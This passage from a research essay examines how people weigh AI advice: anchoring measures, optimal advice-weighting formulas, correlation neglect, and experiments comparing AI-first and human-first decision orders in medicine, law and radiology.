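The last figure is the most informative because its denominator includes only cases in which an overturn could happen. Rosbach and colleagues calculated the 7% rate in the pathology study like the first figure, dividing 38 overturns by all 560 judgments, so it doesn't show that the experts usually kept a correct answer when the AI contradicted it.

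Participants followed good and bad advice almost equally often. In the medical task, they followed each about 54% of the time, and in the football task, they followed good advice 38% of the time and bad advice 37%. Their accuracy improved because the models were right in most of the cases where they disagreed with participants, but there was little sign that participants could tell which cases those were.

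AI-first studies have no switches to count, so researchers often report the rate at which people agree with the AI when it is wrong. This rate also needs a comparison, because people make some of the same mistakes unaided. In Mosier's engine-fire study, the error rate was about 50 percentage points higher with the automated checklist than with the traditional one. That difference measures the automation's effect better than the raw 75% does.

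Agreement with good advice is even weaker evidence of anchoring. Kornowicz and Thommes's participants gave the same answer as the model 69% of the time before seeing any advice. If the experiment had shown the model's answer first, people who ignored it would probably have agreed with it about as often.

### Random advice and control groups

Researchers can avoid several of these problems by assigning the advice at random. If a coin toss decides whether a clinician sees 50% or 70% for a given patient, the two groups' answers should differ only by chance without the advice. A reliable difference between their answers must come from the figure they saw. This method works in AI-first designs because it doesn't require a first estimate.

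The pull can also be measured with advice that is informative, unlike the wheel's numbers. Love and colleagues created recommendations by adding a random error to the true colour proportion. People could estimate the proportion from the display, but the error could affect their answers only through the recommendation. If recommendations that are 4 points too high raise final answers by 2 points on average, the advice has a weight of about 0.5. This estimate is not inflated by the similar answers that a good AI and a competent person would give independently.

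Random assignment shows that different advice produces different answers, but not how people would have answered with no advice. Measuring that requires a control group that gets none. In judge-advisor studies, the control group should answer twice, because people change their minds on a second look and unusually high or low estimates tend to be followed by more ordinary ones, a pattern known as regression toward the mean. *Judgment under Uncertainty* describes flight instructors who misread this pattern. They noticed that trainees landed worse after being praised for an exceptionally smooth landing and concluded that praise did harm, but an exceptional landing is usually followed by a poorer one with or without praise.

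A researcher who picks out people's correct first answers and counts how many later turn wrong can mistakenly attribute all of those changes to the AI, when some would have happened without any advice. Likewise, if the valuer's first price of 400,000 was unusually low for her and a second look alone would have raised it to 420,000, then 20,000 of her move to 450,000 had nothing to do with the AI.

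As a check, Love and colleagues gave no recommendation on 20% of trials and asked people to answer again. They had found in earlier work that such trials also discouraged rushed first answers. Someone who expects help may put little effort into a first estimate and then move far from it, which raises the weight of advice even though the advice has not displaced a considered judgment.

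## When is following AI advice a bias?

A weight of advice of 0.5 means that someone moved halfway from their own initial answer to the AI's, but it doesn't show whether they moved too far. If the AI is much more accurate than the person, halfway may not be far enough. To call the movement a bias, researchers need a standard for how far the person should have moved. The dispute over one pair of experiments shows what goes wrong without such a standard.

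### The pass-or-fail experiments

In *Deciding Fast and Slow*, Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2020) tested whether people anchor on an AI's predictions and whether more time reduces the anchoring. They asked 47 online workers to predict whether a student would pass or fail a class, using ten facts about the student, such as absences and past failures. The AI was a logistic regression, a statistical model much simpler than current AI systems.

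Participants practised on 15 students, and after each answer they saw the correct result and the AI's prediction. The researchers told them that the AI was 85% accurate and chose practice cases that matched that figure, but its accuracy on the full test set was only 66.5%. Participants then judged 36 cases. The researchers had reversed eight of the AI's correct predictions for these cases, so the advice participants saw was right 58.3% of the time.

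Participants saw the AI's prediction from the start and had 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds per case, in blocks of nine cases. They disagreed with the reversed predictions 48% of the time when they had 10 seconds and 67% of the time when they had 25. This rate rose by about one percentage point per second, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.1 to 1.8. On the other 28 cases, they disagreed only about 10% of the time, however long they had. Rastogi and colleagues concluded that people adjust further away from the AI's answer when they have more time.

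In a second experiment, with 479 people, the AI used only seven of the ten facts, so participants had information that it lacked. One group worked without the AI. The other four saw its predictions under different time limits, and one of these also saw whether the AI's confidence was low or high. The AI alone was right in 60% of cases.

| Group | Accuracy on all cases | Accuracy when the AI was wrong and had low confidence |
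|---|---|---|
| No AI, 25 seconds | 61.9% | 61.8% |
| AI, 18 seconds | 61.5% | 36.4% |
| AI, 10 or 25 seconds at random | 61.1% | 36.2% |
| AI, 25 seconds if its confidence was low and 10 if high | 61.0% | 37.5% |
| The same, with the confidence label | 61.9% | 43.8% |

Wrong advice clearly did harm. But overall accuracy was almost the same in every group, so the groups with the AI must have gained about as much from its right answers as they lost from its wrong ones. Extra time alone did little. On the cases in the last column, people with 25 seconds did only about one point better than people with 18. The confidence label seems to have helped more, although no group got the label without the extra time.

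### Collins's objection

Collins thinks "anchoring bias" is the wrong name for giving the AI's predictions a lot of weight in this experiment. The researchers told participants that the AI was 85% accurate, and the practice cases supported that claim. He argues that participants who then relied heavily on its predictions were using the information they had, and he is reluctant to call them biased when the researchers had misled them.

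Some arithmetic supports him. Suppose passing and failing are equally likely, the AI is equally good at predicting both, and its errors are independent of the participant's. Someone who believes the 85% figure should then overrule the AI only when they are more than 85% sure of their own answer. The advice was actually right 58.3% of the time, and someone who knew that should overrule it whenever they are more than 58.3% sure. People working alone in the second experiment were right about 62% of the time, so they can't often have had good reason to be 85% sure.

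Collins also objects to the measure, because disagreement rates on yes-or-no answers don't distinguish adjustment from deference. One participant may start from the AI's "fail" and work towards "pass", while another defers to the AI unless something in the student's record looks clearly wrong. Both would disagree with the AI more often if they had more time to read the record.

Rastogi and colleagues defend the overstated accuracy as realistic, because developers measure a system's accuracy on one set of cases and users may then meet a different kind on which it does worse. That is a good reason to study the situation, but the mistake is then in the accuracy figure rather than in the judgment of the person who believed it.

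The time limits provide a better reply. Each participant worked under different limits, and had heard the same 85% figure whether they had 10 seconds or 25. If trust in that figure fully explained their answers, they should have accepted the reversed predictions equally often under every limit. Instead, they caught more of the reversed predictions when they had more time, without disagreeing more on the other cases. Some of the agreement at 10 seconds therefore seems to have occurred because participants hadn't finished reviewing the student's record.

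I think this reply rebuts the claim that participants were only responding to the stated accuracy. It doesn't establish a bias, because a person with ten seconds and a trusted aid may be right to follow the aid's advice. The evidence is also thin, since it comes from 47 people and a trend barely distinguishable from zero. Collins also suspects an error in the chart, because 10% disagreement on the unaltered cases looks implausibly low.

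### How much weight should advice get?

For numerical estimates, researchers can calculate the best weight. Suppose a person's own estimate is *h*, the AI's is *a*, and the final estimate is (1 − *w*)*h* + *wa*, where *w* is the weight of advice. Suppose also that both sources are unbiased, meaning that their errors average zero, and that the errors are independent, with standard deviations σₕ and σₐ. The final estimate then has an error variance of:

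- (1 − *w*)²σₕ² + *w*²σₐ²

A larger *w* reduces the part of the error that comes from the person and increases the part that comes from the AI. The total is smallest where its derivative, −2(1 − *w*)σₕ² + 2*w*σₐ², equals zero, which gives:

- *w* = σₕ² / (σₕ² + σₐ²)

Suppose a clinician's risk estimates are typically off by 20 percentage points and the AI's by 10. The best weight for her to give the AI's estimate is 400 / (400 + 100), or 0.8. If her own estimate is 40% and the AI's is 70%, she should say 64%. If she splits the difference and says 55%, she has moved too little. Her typical error would be 11.2 points if she always went halfway, compared with 8.9 at the best weight. Even copying the AI every time would be better than going halfway, with a typical error of 10 points. If the AI's typical error were 40 points instead, the best weight would be 0.2, and going halfway would move her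 far too much.

*Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (Liu and Sinchaisri, 2026) derives the same weight for a person who updates by Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising beliefs in light of evidence. In this model, however, the weight depends on what the person believes the variances to be. A clinician who has heard that the AI's typical error is 10 points can reasonably give it a weight of 0.8. If its typical error is really 30, the best weight is about 0.31, and she will rely on it far too much without having reasoned badly. Participants in the pass-or-fail experiments were in a similar position.

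Errors are often correlated, because the person and the AI work from much of the same evidence. If the correlation is ρ, the best weight becomes:

- *w* = (σₕ² − ρσₕσₐ) / (σₕ² + σₐ² − 2ρσₕσₐ)

If the clinician's typical error is 20 and the AI's is 10, the best weight on the AI's estimate rises from 0.8 when their errors are uncorrelated to about 0.89 when the correlation is 0.3, and to 1 when it is 0.5. At that correlation, including the clinician's own estimate doesn't improve accuracy, so she should copy the AI's. Correlation shifts weight towards the more accurate source. If both are equally accurate, the best weight stays at 0.5, but averaging removes less of the error than it would if their errors were uncorrelated.

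When people add up evidence instead of averaging estimates, they can count shared evidence twice. Suppose a patient is as likely as not to have a disease before an X-ray. A doctor and an AI see the same shadow on the scan, and each puts the odds of disease at 3 to 1. If the doctor treats these as two separate pieces of evidence, she multiplies the odds and gets 9 to 1, or 90%, when the shadow justifies only 75%. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) calls this correlation neglect. In the paper's model, it can make an informative AI harmful. When the evidence overlaps moderately, a weak AI makes decisions worse, and only a sufficiently strong one improves them.

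### Do people use advice too little?

Research on advice from other people has repeatedly found egocentric discounting, in which people favour their own opinion and give advice less weight than its accuracy warrants. The average weight of advice of 0.39 fits this pattern, since two equally accurate sources with independent errors should each get 0.5. But the average alone doesn't prove discounting, because by the formula above, 0.39 would be right if the adviser's typical error were about 25% larger than the person's own.

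Studies that compare people's final answers with the AI's are more informative. Collins reanalysed data from a 2018 study by Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey, who had found that people were more willing to use a statistical model's forecasts if they could alter them. Among people who chose the model, those who could make only small adjustments did about as well as the unaltered model, while those who could change ten of its forecasts increased its error. Performance still improved overall because people were more willing to use the model.

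Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, compared people, AI and the two together across 106 experiments. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. When the AI was better than people, the combination did 0.54 worse than the AI alone. When people were better than the AI, the combination did better than either alone.

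In one study that Vaccaro and colleagues reviewed, an AI spotting fake hotel reviews was right 73% of the time, people alone 55%, and people with the AI 69%. People's departures from the AI's answers therefore did more harm than good. When the task was classifying birds, the AI was again right 73% of the time, but people alone were right 81% of the time and people with the AI 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust themselves.

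Generative AI has not removed the gap. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find and analyse 420 more recent papers. People with generative AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, but 0.35 worse than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI. Only 171 of the 1,955 effect sizes included the AI's performance when working alone, so the second figure rests on much less evidence. The researchers did only small checks of the agents' work.

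These averages don't show how individuals weigh advice. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid, 2026) recorded people's beliefs before and after advice. DGP stands for data-generating process, which here means the way the AI's recommendations relate to the truth. In the study, 377 people looked at 160 photographs and gave the probability that the person in each was over 21, then saw an AI's verdict and could revise their answer. The AI was right 76.3% of the time, but participants' accuracy rose only from 61.8% to 66.2%, and their probabilities moved towards its verdict by just 7 points on average.

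Kovach and colleagues told half of the participants how accurate the AI was, including that it correctly labels 83% of people over 21 as "over 21" and wrongly gives that label to about 30% of those who are not. This information barely changed how much people updated their estimates. Taking the figures at face value and treating the AI's errors as independent, Bayes' rule implies that someone who sees a 45% chance that a person is over 21 should move to about 69% after the AI answers "over 21". In the experiment, people who leaned slightly against the AI's answer moved by about 8 points. Someone who starts at 2.5% should move only to about 7%, but participants who started there moved to 32% on average.

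By this standard, the same participants relied too little on the AI when they were unsure and overreacted to it when they were almost certain. The standard may be unfair in both cases. The AI judged from the same photographs, so its verdict probably gave an unsure participant less new information than the calculation assumes. People who were right only 62% of the time may also have been wise to defer to the AI even when they were almost certain.

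Professionals show a similar mixture. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026), 227 radiologists read chest X-rays with and without an AI's predictions. Measured against the combined judgment of five specialists, the AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Yet seeing its predictions did not improve the radiologists' average accuracy. The predictions improved accuracy when the AI was very confident and reduced it when the AI was uncertain.

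The model that best fitted the radiologists' answers combined two mistakes. They gave the AI too little weight, which Agarwal and colleagues call automation neglect, and they treated its predictions as independent of what they had seen for themselves. In the researchers' theory, automation neglect alone could not make the AI harmful, because even an underweighted prediction would still help. The harm has to come from double counting. (Agarwal and colleagues use "automation bias" for giving the AI too much weight relative to one's own information, which differs from the definition used with the pilots.)

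People can therefore give AI advice little weight on average and still follow it in the wrong cases. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) separates two losses. People suffer a reliance loss when they follow the AI too often or too rarely overall, and a discrimination loss when they follow it about the right number of times but in the wrong cases. The paper reanalyses a 2021 experiment by Gagan Bansal and colleagues that used law-school admission questions. Participants had followed the AI more often than was ideal, but this caused only a small loss. Following it on the wrong questions caused a much larger one.

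Collins concludes that people's usual problem with AI advice is too little anchoring. The evidence mostly supports him for tasks in which the AI is clearly better than the person. It doesn't support telling people to follow AI more in general, since the people classifying birds would have been less accurate if they had.

### When stopping close to the advice makes sense

A person can work sensibly and still give an answer that is too close to the AI's. In the resource-rational account of anchoring developed by Falk Lieder, Thomas Griffiths and colleagues, each adjustment improves the estimate less than the last, so at some point another adjustment isn't worth the time.

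Suppose the clinician starts from the AI's figure, and each look at the patient's record takes five seconds and halves her expected error, from 20 points to 10, then 5, then 2.5. If five seconds are worth 4 points of accuracy to her, she should stop after two looks, because a third would gain only 2.5 points. Her answers will on average be too close to the AI's, which makes them biased in the statistical sense, but she would do worse overall if she spent longer on each patient.

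Rastogi and colleagues interpret their time effect as support for this account. But their participants could not move on until the time for each case ran out, so stopping early saved them effort but no time. Even with 25 seconds, they still followed a third of the reversed predictions. The four studies by Röseler and colleagues, which found no effect of time pressure on anchoring, are also hard to reconcile with the account. Almost any answer looks reasonable if thinking takes enough effort, so researchers need to measure that effort separately before they use it to excuse an error.

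People may also follow a recommendation because being wrong after rejecting it has serious consequences. In *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, McLaughlin and Spiess (2022) model a judge who must jail or release a defendant. Suppose releasing someone who reoffends is three times as bad as jailing someone who would have caused no trouble. The judge should then release anyone whose risk of reoffending is at most 1 / (1 + 3), or 25%.

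Suppose an algorithm recommends jail, and the judge expects an extra personal penalty of 6, perhaps an audit or bad press, if they release the defendant and the defendant reoffends. The threshold falls to 1 / (1 + 3 + 6), or 10%. A judge who has considered everything, including the recommendation, and puts the risk at 15% will now jail a person they would otherwise release. The recommendation has changed the decision without distorting the judge's estimate of the risk, so this isn't anchoring, though it would look the same in a record of decisions. Officials who rarely override RisCanvi may be in the same position.

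This can be a rational response to the judge's incentives, but it is a loss for everyone else because the judge's own knowledge of the case no longer affects the outcome. A warning about anchoring would not change those incentives. McLaughlin and Spiess suggest that designers make the algorithm recommend the cautious option less often, or give no recommendation when it is uncertain.

### What an experiment needs before it can call the pull a bias

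*Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions* (Hullman, Kale and Hartline, 2024) argues that researchers can fault people's decisions only if participants had enough information, in principle, to work out the best one. Participants need to know their options, how the researchers will score their decisions, and how the AI's output relates to the truth. Hullman and colleagues examined 39 studies of AI-assisted decisions that drew conclusions about people's flaws, and only 10 met this standard in at least one condition. Some researchers gave enough information but got it wrong, most often by stating an accuracy that differed from the AI's accuracy on the cases people saw, as happened in the pass-or-fail experiments.

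For a number that participants know to be random, as on the wheel, the right weight is simply zero. When the advice is informative, an experiment has to meet several conditions:

- Participants know the AI's true accuracy on the cases in front of them, or the researchers measure what participants believe and judge them by that. Kovach and colleagues point out that without knowledge of the AI's accuracy there is no single correct way to update.
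- The researchers know how accurate people are without the AI on the same kind of case, and how far their errors overlap with the AI's.
- The results cover right advice as well as wrong. Any weight above zero does harm when the AI is wrong, so harm in those cases alone can't show that the weight was too high.
- Participants pay no extra price for disagreeing with the AI, and the researchers take the cost of time and effort into account.

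Researchers can then compare the weight people gave the advice with the weight it deserved. Comparing it with the weight people give another source is not enough. *One AI Signal, Many Human Judgments* (2026), a study of credibility labels on online information, estimated that people gave an AI's signal roughly a fifth to a third as much weight per unit of evidence as they gave other people's judgments. As the study acknowledges, this doesn't show that they gave the AI too little weight, since they may have given other people too much.

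Experimenters can sometimes detect a bias without working out how much weight the advice deserves, by changing something that should make no difference. If people with the same evidence, putting in the same effort, give identical advice more weight when they see it before making their own judgment than when they see it afterwards, at least one of the two weights must be wrong. This test is harder to apply when several answers are defensible. Experimenters can show that the AI's advice moved people by randomly varying which way it leans, but someone who moves from one defensible answer to another has not necessarily made a mistake.

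## Does it matter whether the AI or the person answers first?

RisCanvi shows officials its assessment first, but a designer could easily have the AI's answer appear only after the person has recorded their own. In most experiments that compare the two orders, people who answer first follow the AI less. They therefore make fewer mistakes when the AI is wrong but more when it is right, so the effect on overall accuracy tends to be small and depends on how good the AI is.

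### Wrong advice in the criminal cases

In the first experiment by Agudo and colleagues, the AI was right about two of the three cases and wrong about the last, where it contradicted the testimonies. Participants read the testimonies and then completed two steps. In one, they saw the AI's assessment of the defendant's guilt (high or low) and confirmed or modified it. In the other, they gave their own judgment (high, medium or low) with the AI's assessment hidden. The human-first group gave their own judgment before the AI step, and the AI-first group gave it afterwards.

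| Participants who judged correctly | Human-first | AI-first |
|---|---|---|
| Own judgment, AI wrong | 66.2% | 36.8% |
| Own judgment, AI right (both cases correct) | 35.1% | 63.2% |
| Confirming or modifying the AI's assessment, AI wrong | 43.2% | 34.2% |

The human-first participants gave the judgments in the first row before seeing any advice on the case, so that row compares people who had seen wrong advice with people who had seen none. It measures the harm done by wrong advice, which makes it weaker evidence for answering first than it looks. The second row measures the benefit of right advice in the same way.

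Only the third row compares the two orders after both groups had seen the wrong advice. There, the human-first group's lead shrinks to 9 points, which could easily be chance (p = 0.26). Of the 74 people in that group, 49 were right before they saw the AI's assessment and 32 were right afterwards, so recording a correct judgment first did not reliably protect them.

However, only 25 of the 150 people adopted the AI's wrong answer, 10 in the human-first group and 15 in the AI-first group. Everyone else who got the case wrong at this step chose "medium" (32 people in the human-first group and 35 in the AI-first group). This looks like partial adjustment, although on a three-point scale "medium" could also mean that someone didn't know whether to believe the witnesses or the machine.

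In the second experiment, Agudo and colleagues gave 260 native Spanish speakers nine cases with clearer testimonies and asked them to rate the defendant's guilt on a finer scale, from 0 to 100. The AI was wrong about three of the cases. When the testimonies pointed to innocence and the AI to guilt, the average rating was 18.1 among people who had not yet seen the AI's assessment and 28.2 among those who had. When the testimonies pointed to guilt and the AI to innocence, the averages were 79.8 and 70.8. Wrong advice moved ratings by a modest 9 or 10 points, and the averages stayed on the correct side of the scale. Right advice made no reliable difference this time.

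Once both groups had seen the wrong advice, the order again made almost no difference. In the human-first group, 31.3% judged all three of these cases correctly, compared with 29.5% in the AI-first group. Agudo and colleagues still recommend that people judge first, but add that a third party should settle disagreements, because a wrong assessment from the AI can lead people to abandon an accurate first judgment.

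### Answering first as a forcing step

In medicine, a cognitive forcing function is a step that interrupts quick judgment at the moment of decision and makes people think, such as a checklist, a diagnostic time-out or a requirement to rule out an alternative. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, applied the idea to AI advice. They showed online workers pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one that had fewer. A simulated AI suggested replacements and explained them. One group had to choose before seeing the suggestion and could then change their answer. Of two other forcing designs, one delayed the suggestion and the other showed it only on request.

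The experiment had 199 participants across six conditions. The forcing designs reduced reliance on wrong suggestions, compared with showing the suggestion and explanation immediately, but did not eliminate it. Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced this reliance most. People who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more than people who don't.

Agudo and colleagues, describing the same experiment, report that when the AI was wrong, participants who answered first did better than those who saw its answer first. That result alone can't show whether answering first made people more discerning or just more stubborn, because a stubborn person also does well when the advice is bad.

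An experiment with 19 veterinary radiologists is more informative because it also covers correct advice. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) asked them to check X-rays of 40 dogs for 33 possible findings each. An AI gave a confidence score for each finding and flagged those at 60% or above. Eleven radiologists saw these results from the start, while the other eight recorded provisional diagnoses before seeing them.

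The AI-first radiologists reported 71% of the findings that the AI flagged, compared with 65% in the human-first group. To isolate the influence of the flags, Fogliato and colleagues compared findings on either side of the 60% confidence threshold for flagging. On the X-ray, a finding with 59% confidence should look much like one with 61%, but only the second has a flag. At the threshold, the chance that a radiologist reported the finding jumped by 24 percentage points in the AI-first group and by 11 in the human-first group.

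The 11-point jump is surprising because the human-first radiologists changed only 70 of their 10,560 provisional diagnoses after seeing the AI's output, including about 5% of those that disagreed with it. Part of the jump probably reflects real differences between the flagged and unflagged findings, or an imperfect statistical fit. If so, the 13-point gap between the groups is a better estimate of the effect of seeing the flags early than the full 24 points.

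Following the AI more often had a cost and a benefit. Fogliato and colleagues compared accuracy on the findings about which they expected radiologists to disagree least, where the correct answer was most certain:

| | AI-first | Human-first |
|---|---|---|
| AI right | 96% | 94% |
| AI wrong | 62% | 66% |

These differences are small, and so were the groups, but the results are consistent with people taking less of the AI's advice, right or wrong, when they answer first. Across all findings, the AI alone was 94% accurate, compared with 91% for the AI-first group and 90% for the human-first group. The experiment was too small to confirm the difference between the two groups.

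The AI's extra influence on the AI-first group came mostly from findings that didn't need urgent care. When the AI flagged one of these, the AI-first radiologists reported it 76% of the time and the human-first radiologists 65%. For critical findings, the figures were 67% and 65%. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that the radiologists put more effort into diagnosing critical findings and paid less attention to whether the AI had flagged them.

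Seeing the AI's answer early may also have made radiologists more cautious. When they reported a critical finding that the AI had not flagged, radiologists in the AI-first group said they would ask a colleague for a second opinion 22% of the time, compared with 9% in the human-first group. The AI-first group also found the AI useful on 36% of the images, compared with 17% for the human-first group. Both groups averaged about 190 seconds per image, so the human-first order did not noticeably slow the work.

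Kraft, Theissler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics*, had eight professional sleep scorers mark brief disruptions of sleep in overnight recordings. The scorers counted the disruptions more accurately when they used an AI to check their own completed scoring than when they had it from the start, but scoring first took longer. Most of them still preferred to have the AI from the start.

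Experiments in which people predicted how defendants would behave have found that order has little or no effect. In a 2019 study, Ben Green and Yiling Chen asked participants how likely a defendant was to miss a court date or be arrested before trial. According to Agudo and colleagues, people who made a prediction, saw an algorithm's score and then revised were more accurate than people who saw the score first or not at all. Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues describe this gain as marginal. A similar experiment that Fogliato ran with Alexandra Chouldechova and Zachary Lipton in 2021 found neither anchoring nor a difference in accuracy between the orders.

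In a 2019 study by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, participants predicted whether defendants would reoffend within two years, then saw a computer program's prediction and usually kept their own. Agudo and colleagues think answering first may have been one reason. But the study had no AI-first group for comparison, and participants knew that the program was right only 68% of the time, which may have been reason enough to ignore it.

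### When seeing the AI's answer first helps

If people tend to underuse good advice, showing it early could make them more accurate. *The Debiasing Effects of Algorithmic Advice* (Joaquin, 2023), a master's thesis, tested this with a task in which people usually react too little to new information, a tendency called conservatism. After practising on 18 companies, participants estimated a start-up's chance of success from four ratings, such as the ability of its leaders and the strength of its competitors. Participants without advice overestimated low chances and underestimated high ones, as conservatism predicts.

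Joaquin told the participants who got advice that the AI was 80% accurate, but in fact it always gave the correct probability. The 183 participants missed the correct figure by the following averages:

- 12.7 percentage points if they saw the AI's figure first
- 18.6 if they answered first and then revised
- 20.7 if they had no advice

The difference between the last two was not statistically significant, so people who answered first got little measurable benefit from perfect advice. They were also reminded of their first estimate when they revised, which may have helped keep their answers close to it.

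This is good evidence that people can fail to benefit from advice when they answer first. It is weaker evidence that early advice corrects conservatism, because the AI's answer was always correct, so people could have scored well by copying it without understanding the ratings any better. If the AI had been wrong, following it as readily would have increased the error.

Evidence from doctors points the same way, though less clearly. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) gave 70 clinicians written cases to diagnose with a customised version of GPT-4. Some saw its analysis before giving their own, and others worked alone first and then revised. Clinicians scored 75% with ordinary resources such as medical databases, 82% when they answered before the AI and 85% when they answered after it. The 3-point difference was not significant,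 but the trial could not reliably detect differences smaller than about 10 points.

The AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 16) on the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts of the answer that would affect a patient most directly. Everett and colleagues call the trial exploratory, and this result needs confirmation. The human-first clinicians did use the AI's analysis. After they saw it, their scores on those same parts rose in 52 cases and fell in 12. The radiologists, by contrast, almost never changed their minds. One possible reason is that GPT-4 criticised the clinicians' reasoning and discussed the case with them, whereas the radiologists got only flags and percentages.

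When the person goes first, their answer can also bias the AI. In the trial, the clinicians pasted their own answers into the system together with the case, and GPT-4 seems to have anchored on them, even though it was instructed to disregard them. In a sample of 58 cases, all three of the clinician's initial diagnoses appeared in the AI's output 48% of the time in the human-first group, compared with 3% in the AI-first group. A clinician may mistake this agreement for an independent second opinion. Designers can avoid this by having the AI produce its analysis before it receives the clinician's answer.

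Answering first can also protect a person's correct answers, but the person may still not make full use of the AI. In *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, clinicians rarely changed a correct first answer to an incorrect one after seeing the AI's suggestions. They included the correct diagnosis in their top three in 57.5% of cases with AI help and 37.2% without it. GPT-5 alone did so in 77.1%.

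Older research on advice from people helps to explain why the findings vary. Participants in Rader, Soll and Larrick's study moved away from advice they saw first, but that advice was close to what most people would have said anyway. Joaquin points out that the effect reversed when the advice was extreme. People who saw extreme advice first ended up closer to it and less accurate than people who answered before seeing it. An AI that usually agrees with its users but occasionally makes a large mistake might therefore do more harm when it answers first than its average influence suggests.

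Joaquin also describes a 2006 study by Koehler and Beauregard in which people estimated the years of historical events. Those who saw another person's estimate first gave answers closer to it and were more confident that it was accurate. Koehler and Beauregard called this an illusion of confirmation. If a clinician reads the AI's 70% and then makes her own estimate of 65%, the closeness of the two figures may reassure her even though hers is not independent evidence.

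### Why the order might matter

A recorded answer could itself act as an anchor. A clinician who has typed 40% may adjust too little when she sees the AI's 70%. She may also feel committed to her answer. Fogliato and colleagues cite research on sunk costs and cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of acting against one's own stated view, and evidence that people feel more regret after reversing a decision, even when the reversal improves the result. Alternatively, the work behind the answer may matter more than the answer itself, because the clinician had to examine the patient's record to reach 40% and can check the AI's figure against what she found.

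Answering first could anchor or commit people to their own answer, in which case they should take less advice, whether the advice is right or wrong. It could instead make them examine the evidence, and they should then become better at telling right advice from wrong. The radiologists' results fit the first explanation better, since those who answered first did slightly worse when the AI was right. The start-up results also fit it better, since people who answered first barely benefited from perfect advice.

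The criminal cases are harder to explain this way. Both groups had read the testimonies before they saw the AI's assessment, so the human-first group had no head start on the evidence. This may be why the order made so little difference. But the human-first group had also recorded a judgment, and if that had acted as a strong anchor or commitment, more of them should have kept it.

Fogliato and colleagues suggest another explanation: people dislike reopening finished work. The human-first radiologists often spent little time on the AI's output, and they rated its effect on their speed at 2.5 out of 7, compared with 4.2 in the AI-first group. The human-first group may have kept their diagnoses because rechecking them was tedious, even if they felt no attachment to them.

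None of these experiments separates the explanations, but some fairly simple additions would help:

- Some participants could study the case for a fixed time without answering before the AI's answer appears. If examining the evidence is what matters, they should resist wrong advice about as well as people who recorded an answer.
- Others could see a stranger's estimate before the AI's. If any earlier number works as a rival anchor, the stranger's should hold people back from the AI's figure about as much as their own would.
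- Researchers could tell some participants that a colleague will read their first answer, and tell others that the system will delete it. Commitment should be stronger in the first group, while an anchor should work equally well in both.
- For the final answer, some participants could fill in a blank form instead of editing their first one. If they had been avoiding the effort of reopening the case, they should now revise more often.

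If the results showed that the benefit of answering first comes from examining the evidence, a system could require people to look at the case without making them commit to a number. They might then resist bad advice without also rejecting good advice.

### Combining independent answers

Both orders leave one person to decide how much to trust the AI. An alternative is to collect the two answers separately and combine them by a fixed rule. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, studied a version called the hybrid confirmation tree, in which a person and an AI answer independently. If they agree, that answer stands. If not, a second person who has not seen the AI's advice breaks the tie.

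Suppose each person is right with probability *p* and the AI with probability *q*, and their errors are independent. The tree then gives the right answer with probability:

- *pq* + *p*²(1 − *q*) + *p*(1 − *p*)*q*

The final answer is right in three cases: the first person and the AI are both right, only the first person is right and the second person sides with them, or only the AI is right and the second person sides with it. If people are right 75% of the time and the AI 80%, the total is 0.60 + 0.11 + 0.15, or about 86%.

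Berger and colleagues applied the rule to ten existing datasets containing about 41,800 judgments by 1,229 people. The tasks included diagnosing skin cancer, spotting deepfake videos and predicting whether offenders would be rearrested. In every dataset, the rule was more accurate than people who received the AI's advice. The gains ranged from 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points, with a pooled estimate of 4.45 (95% interval 3.73 to 5.27).

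The gains came from cases in which the first person and the AI disagreed, about a third of the total:

| When the first person and the AI disagreed | Advised person | Tie-breaker |
|---|---|---|
| Sided with the AI when it was right | 34% | 71% |
| Sided against the AI when it was wrong | 80% | 47% |

People who answered before seeing the AI's advice mostly kept their own answer when the two disagreed. This helped when the AI was wrong, but in these disagreements the AI was more often right. The tie-breakers, who had no earlier answer to defend, sided with a correct AI twice as often as the people who answered first. But they were much worse at rejecting a wrong AI answer, because people tend to make mistakes on the same cases as the AI.

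That overlap makes the tree less accurate than the formula suggests. With the observed rates for tie-breakers, its accuracy in the example above falls from 86% to about 81%. That is still higher than the roughly 79% expected for advised people at their observed rates, but the tree is a poor choice where missing the AI's errors would be especially harmful. Across the ten datasets, it was about 12 points less accurate than advised people when the AI was wrong and about 10 points more accurate when the AI was right, which was 77% of the time.

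The comparison also favours the tree because the tree can involve two people, while the advice system involves only one. Some of the tree's advantage may come from the second person rather than from independent judgment. A fairer test would also let an advised person consult a colleague when they disagreed with the AI.

The tree's main drawback is that it needs a second person to break the tie in between a fifth and a half of cases, depending on the task. Berger and colleagues suggest giving this role to senior experts, who would then see only the disputed cases. Their results support this: the tree did better than advice when the tie-breaker had average or high ability, but worse when the tie-breaker was among the weakest performers. The tree also did worse than three versions of explained advice in a task about fake hotel reviews, where people alone were right only 51% of the time and the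 AI 87%. A tie-breaker who is nearly guessing adds little, and people would have done better to follow the AI more often.

Berger and colleagues calculated these results from answers people had already given, so we can't tell from this data how the tree would perform in use. A doctor who knows that someone else will settle any disagreement may take less care over her own answer. The tie-breaker would also know that the case was disputed, and might guess which answer came from the AI.

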